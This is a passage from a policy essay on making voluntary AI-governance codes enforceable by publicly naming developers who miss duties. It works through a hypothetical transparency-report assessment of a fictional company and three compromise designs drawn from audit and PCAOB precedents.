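A company that dislikes a finding can leave, as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code. Whole schemes can also disappear. *Going After the Gatekeepers* (2026), a Governance & Accountability Institute newsletter on sustainability reporting, relayed news that attorneys general from 16 US states had questioned the four largest accounting firms about their ties to climate-disclosure bodies and a net-zero alliance. The alliance had shut down that January. The newsletter does not establish that political pressure closed it, but a voluntary scheme for AI would be exposed to similar pressure.

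Governments can discourage companies from leaving a voluntary code by attaching benefits to membership, as the EU did by linking its code of practice to the AI Act. They could also favour signatories when buying AI services. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord likewise needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. A code should at least prevent a company from stopping an assessment by resigning halfway through.

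The objection that a finding may do a leading developer little harm is harder to answer. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a business that has designed its software around one of them can't switch quickly. If the alternatives have similar records, it has little reason to try. Years of poor published scores didn't make Twitter comply either.

Supporters can point to other audiences that could matter more than individual subscribers, such as researchers choosing an employer, government buyers and the Federal Trade Commission. Johnson's results for areas with weak unions are a reason for caution. Better procedures can raise p and lower f, but they have much less effect on L, which is probably the biggest practical weakness of naming as a substitute for law.

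Officials could also misuse the power by investigating a company they dislike and sparing one they favour. Staff at the federal testing centre were reportedly briefing the White House informally, which makes this more than a theoretical concern. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review whenever the government tries to restrict an AI model. Naming a company is milder than restricting its model, but the company should still be able to appeal.

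Fixed rules would help more than promises of good faith. One option is to assign assessors at random, which Anthropic supports, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). The assessor could also publish every result on a set date, including those that clear a company. But officials would still decide which duties to check, and a government could choose the ones its favourite company meets.

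Finally, developers outside the system might gain an advantage. A Chinese developer, or an American one that refused to sign, would avoid the cost of compliance and the risk of a bad finding. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release because even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. An assessor who examined records after the launch would not delay it.

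Not all of the companies regard outside checks as a serious handicap. In Pielemeier and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI wanted every state law to require independent audits, and Google proposed annual audits that would initially look at whether a company had followed its own process. Microsoft linked outside testing to a licensing scheme, and Meta did not mention external audits. Google's proposal would produce most of the evidence needed for a public list of violators, although supporting audits doesn't mean supporting such a list.

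### A mechanism for one clause

The G7 code's request for a transparency report on every significant new release is a good clause to start with, because an assessor with modest access can check the report's date and contents. The design below is hypothetical but borrows several parts from existing proposals.

The duty needs new wording, because a company can always claim that a release was not "significant". A signatory would publish its report by the day any customer can first use a new model, whether the company calls it a preview, an experiment or a finished product. A model would count as new if it had a new name or version number, or if the company's own tests put it in a higher risk category. The report would cover the model's abilities, limits and safety test results, and would identify any outside testers and the dates they had access.

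Kalkar and colleagues recommend that each signatory pay a yearly fee into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the assessor. Neither the companies nor the assessors would have any role in governing the administrator. They would also bar assessors from selling advice to companies they evaluate. An assessor who held shares in Varnholt would have to stand aside.

Checking the date requires no special access. To check the contents, the assessor would review the release log, the original test results and the correspondence with outside testers, and could interview the staff who wrote the report. The assessor could do this work in the company's offices and on its computers, so that sensitive files never left the building. Charnock and colleagues would require a developer that refuses a request for information to tell the evaluator why.

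The company would then have 14 days to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, so a company could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. If Varnholt still disagreed, a panel that had no part in the original assessment and was paid from the common fund would decide. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, so that only the fact of the assessment would be published. That might attract more companies, but it would defeat the purpose of naming.

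A single label for every failure would treat a report that was two days late like a false one, so the findings need grades.

| Finding | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The report appeared on time and matches the records |
| Kept late | An accurate report appeared within seven days of release |
| Broken | No report appeared within seven days, or the report misstates something important |
| Could not verify | The company withheld records, or the records do not settle the question |

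The assessor would publish every finding with its reasons, the company's reply and a note on whether any redactions were material. Each finding would cover one version of one model. Kalkar and colleagues warn against generalizing such a result to a developer or a family of models, but headline writers would tend to do so.

Suppose Varnholt gives paying subscribers a "preview" on 3 March and publishes its report on 24 March. Varnholt replies that the preview didn't count, but the duty covers previews, so the finding is "broken". Varnholt also wrote in the report that outsiders tested the model for two weeks. If the log records only two days of access, the assessor adds this as a second reason for the finding.

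Varnholt would stay on the list of current violators until it corrected the report and published the one for its next model on time. The finding would then move to a dated archive, so that researchers could still see a pattern. If the assessor had made the mistake, the correction would appear in the same place as the original finding, and Varnholt would come off the list immediately. A company with repeated violations could lose its membership. SLCP's *Accountability rules for signatories*, which govern a voluntary labour-standards charter in the clothing industry, already allow the organisers to remove signatories that don't comply.

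A missing report is nearly impossible to hide and hard to allege by mistake, so in the model p is high and f is low. With invented values of p = 0.95 and f = 0.01, complying with a duty that costs 20 is worthwhile if the loss is just over 21. A false statement inside a report is harder to detect. If p were 0.4 and f were 0.05, the loss would have to exceed 57. Naming would therefore work best at getting reports published on time, and even a perfect record would not prove that Varnholt's models were safe.

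### Three compromises

The full design gives outsiders more power than the United States has so far accepted. Three weaker versions would each give up something different.

#### Naming only non-reporters

The OECD could publish a list of companies that pledged to report and missed the deadline. It already knows which companies pledged and which missed the deadline, so publishing the list would cost almost nothing and require very little judgement. The UN Global Compact has expelled thousands of companies on similar grounds.

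The list would not show whether the submitted reports were true. It could even favor a company that filed an evasive report over one that openly left the scheme. The OECD would also need to set a firm deadline. The list is still worth publishing as a first step, mainly because it would establish that voluntary promises have deadlines.

#### Publishing audit summaries

The six companies in the White House accord are already supposed to hire auditors, and they could agree to publish a summary of each audit. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the supporting evidence. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. A summary would normally include the scope, the main findings, the auditor's access and any important limitations.

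Without a required format, summaries could contain very little information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on outside audits was inconsistent, and that developers often mentioned evaluators only in general terms. The PCAOB's early public reports had a similar problem, even though the law required the board to publish its inspection findings. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the board at first included only limited categories of deficiencies and left out its observations on firms' quality control. It later added a section on other types of deficiencies.

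What the auditor examines also matters. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, and a clear summary of a narrow audit would not change that. State law may eventually help. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and California has created a system for approving verification organisations, although it doesn't require developers to use them.

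#### Confidential findings, published if not remedied

The PCAOB offers an American precedent for keeping a finding private while the company fixes the problem. When it first publishes an inspection report, it withholds its criticisms of the audit firm's quality control. PCAOB's *Remediation* says these become public if the firm does not address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The firm doesn't have to solve everything in that time, but it must show "substantial, good faith progress", a standard quoted in PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*.

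The audit firm can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, to review the decision before publication. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes the board's decision narrowly, as a judgement on whether the firm did enough about the particular criticisms during those 12 months.

This approach would suit a continuing weakness, such as poor monitoring of AI agents, because immediate publication might help an attacker. It would also protect companies from many false accusations. But it weakens the incentive to comply before anyone checks. With the earlier figures and p = 0.5, complying from the start would cost a company 20. If it waited, it would pay 20 to fix the problem only if the assessor found it, for an expected cost of 10.

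A company also cannot go back and meet a deadline it missed, such as publishing a safety report before a release three months ago. Governments could publish missed deadlines and repeat violations immediately, and allow time for repairs only when they first find a continuing weakness. Twelve months is also too long for those repairs, because the industry may release several models in that time. Ninety days would be more reasonable in most cases.

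#### Which American objections each would meet

None of the three compromises requires approval before a release, so all three largely answer the objection that oversight slows innovation. They could also stay within the G7 and the OECD, where China has no vote, and omitting any duty to remove lawful speech would answer the concern about censorship. They differ more in how well they answer objections about sovereignty and the power of international bodies.

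| Compromise | American objections it would meet | American objections that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Name non-reporters | Foreign officials would not judge a company's conduct or see its records | An international body would still publish a list that could embarrass American companies |
| Publish audit summaries | American auditors could do the work, and no international body would need new powers | Foreign governments could use the summaries to criticise American companies |
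| Publish unremedied findings | A company could avoid publicity by fixing the problem, and sensitive details could stay private | Someone would have the power to judge the company, which would be acceptable only if that body were American |

Publishing audit summaries fits current American policy most easily, but it would reveal the least if companies decided what the audits covered. Delayed publication would put more pressure on a company that refused to fix a known problem, and American officials would have trouble calling it a foreign idea. But it would need an assessor that the company did not choose.

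An American body could make findings about American developers, while European, Japanese and Canadian bodies did the same for theirs. The OECD would only have to link to the results. This would answer much of the sovereignty objection, but other governments would have to trust the American assessor. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They might be less reluctant if each country used the same wording for the duty, published every finding in the same format and let assessors from the other countries review a sample of its cases. The Trump administration might refuse even that review.
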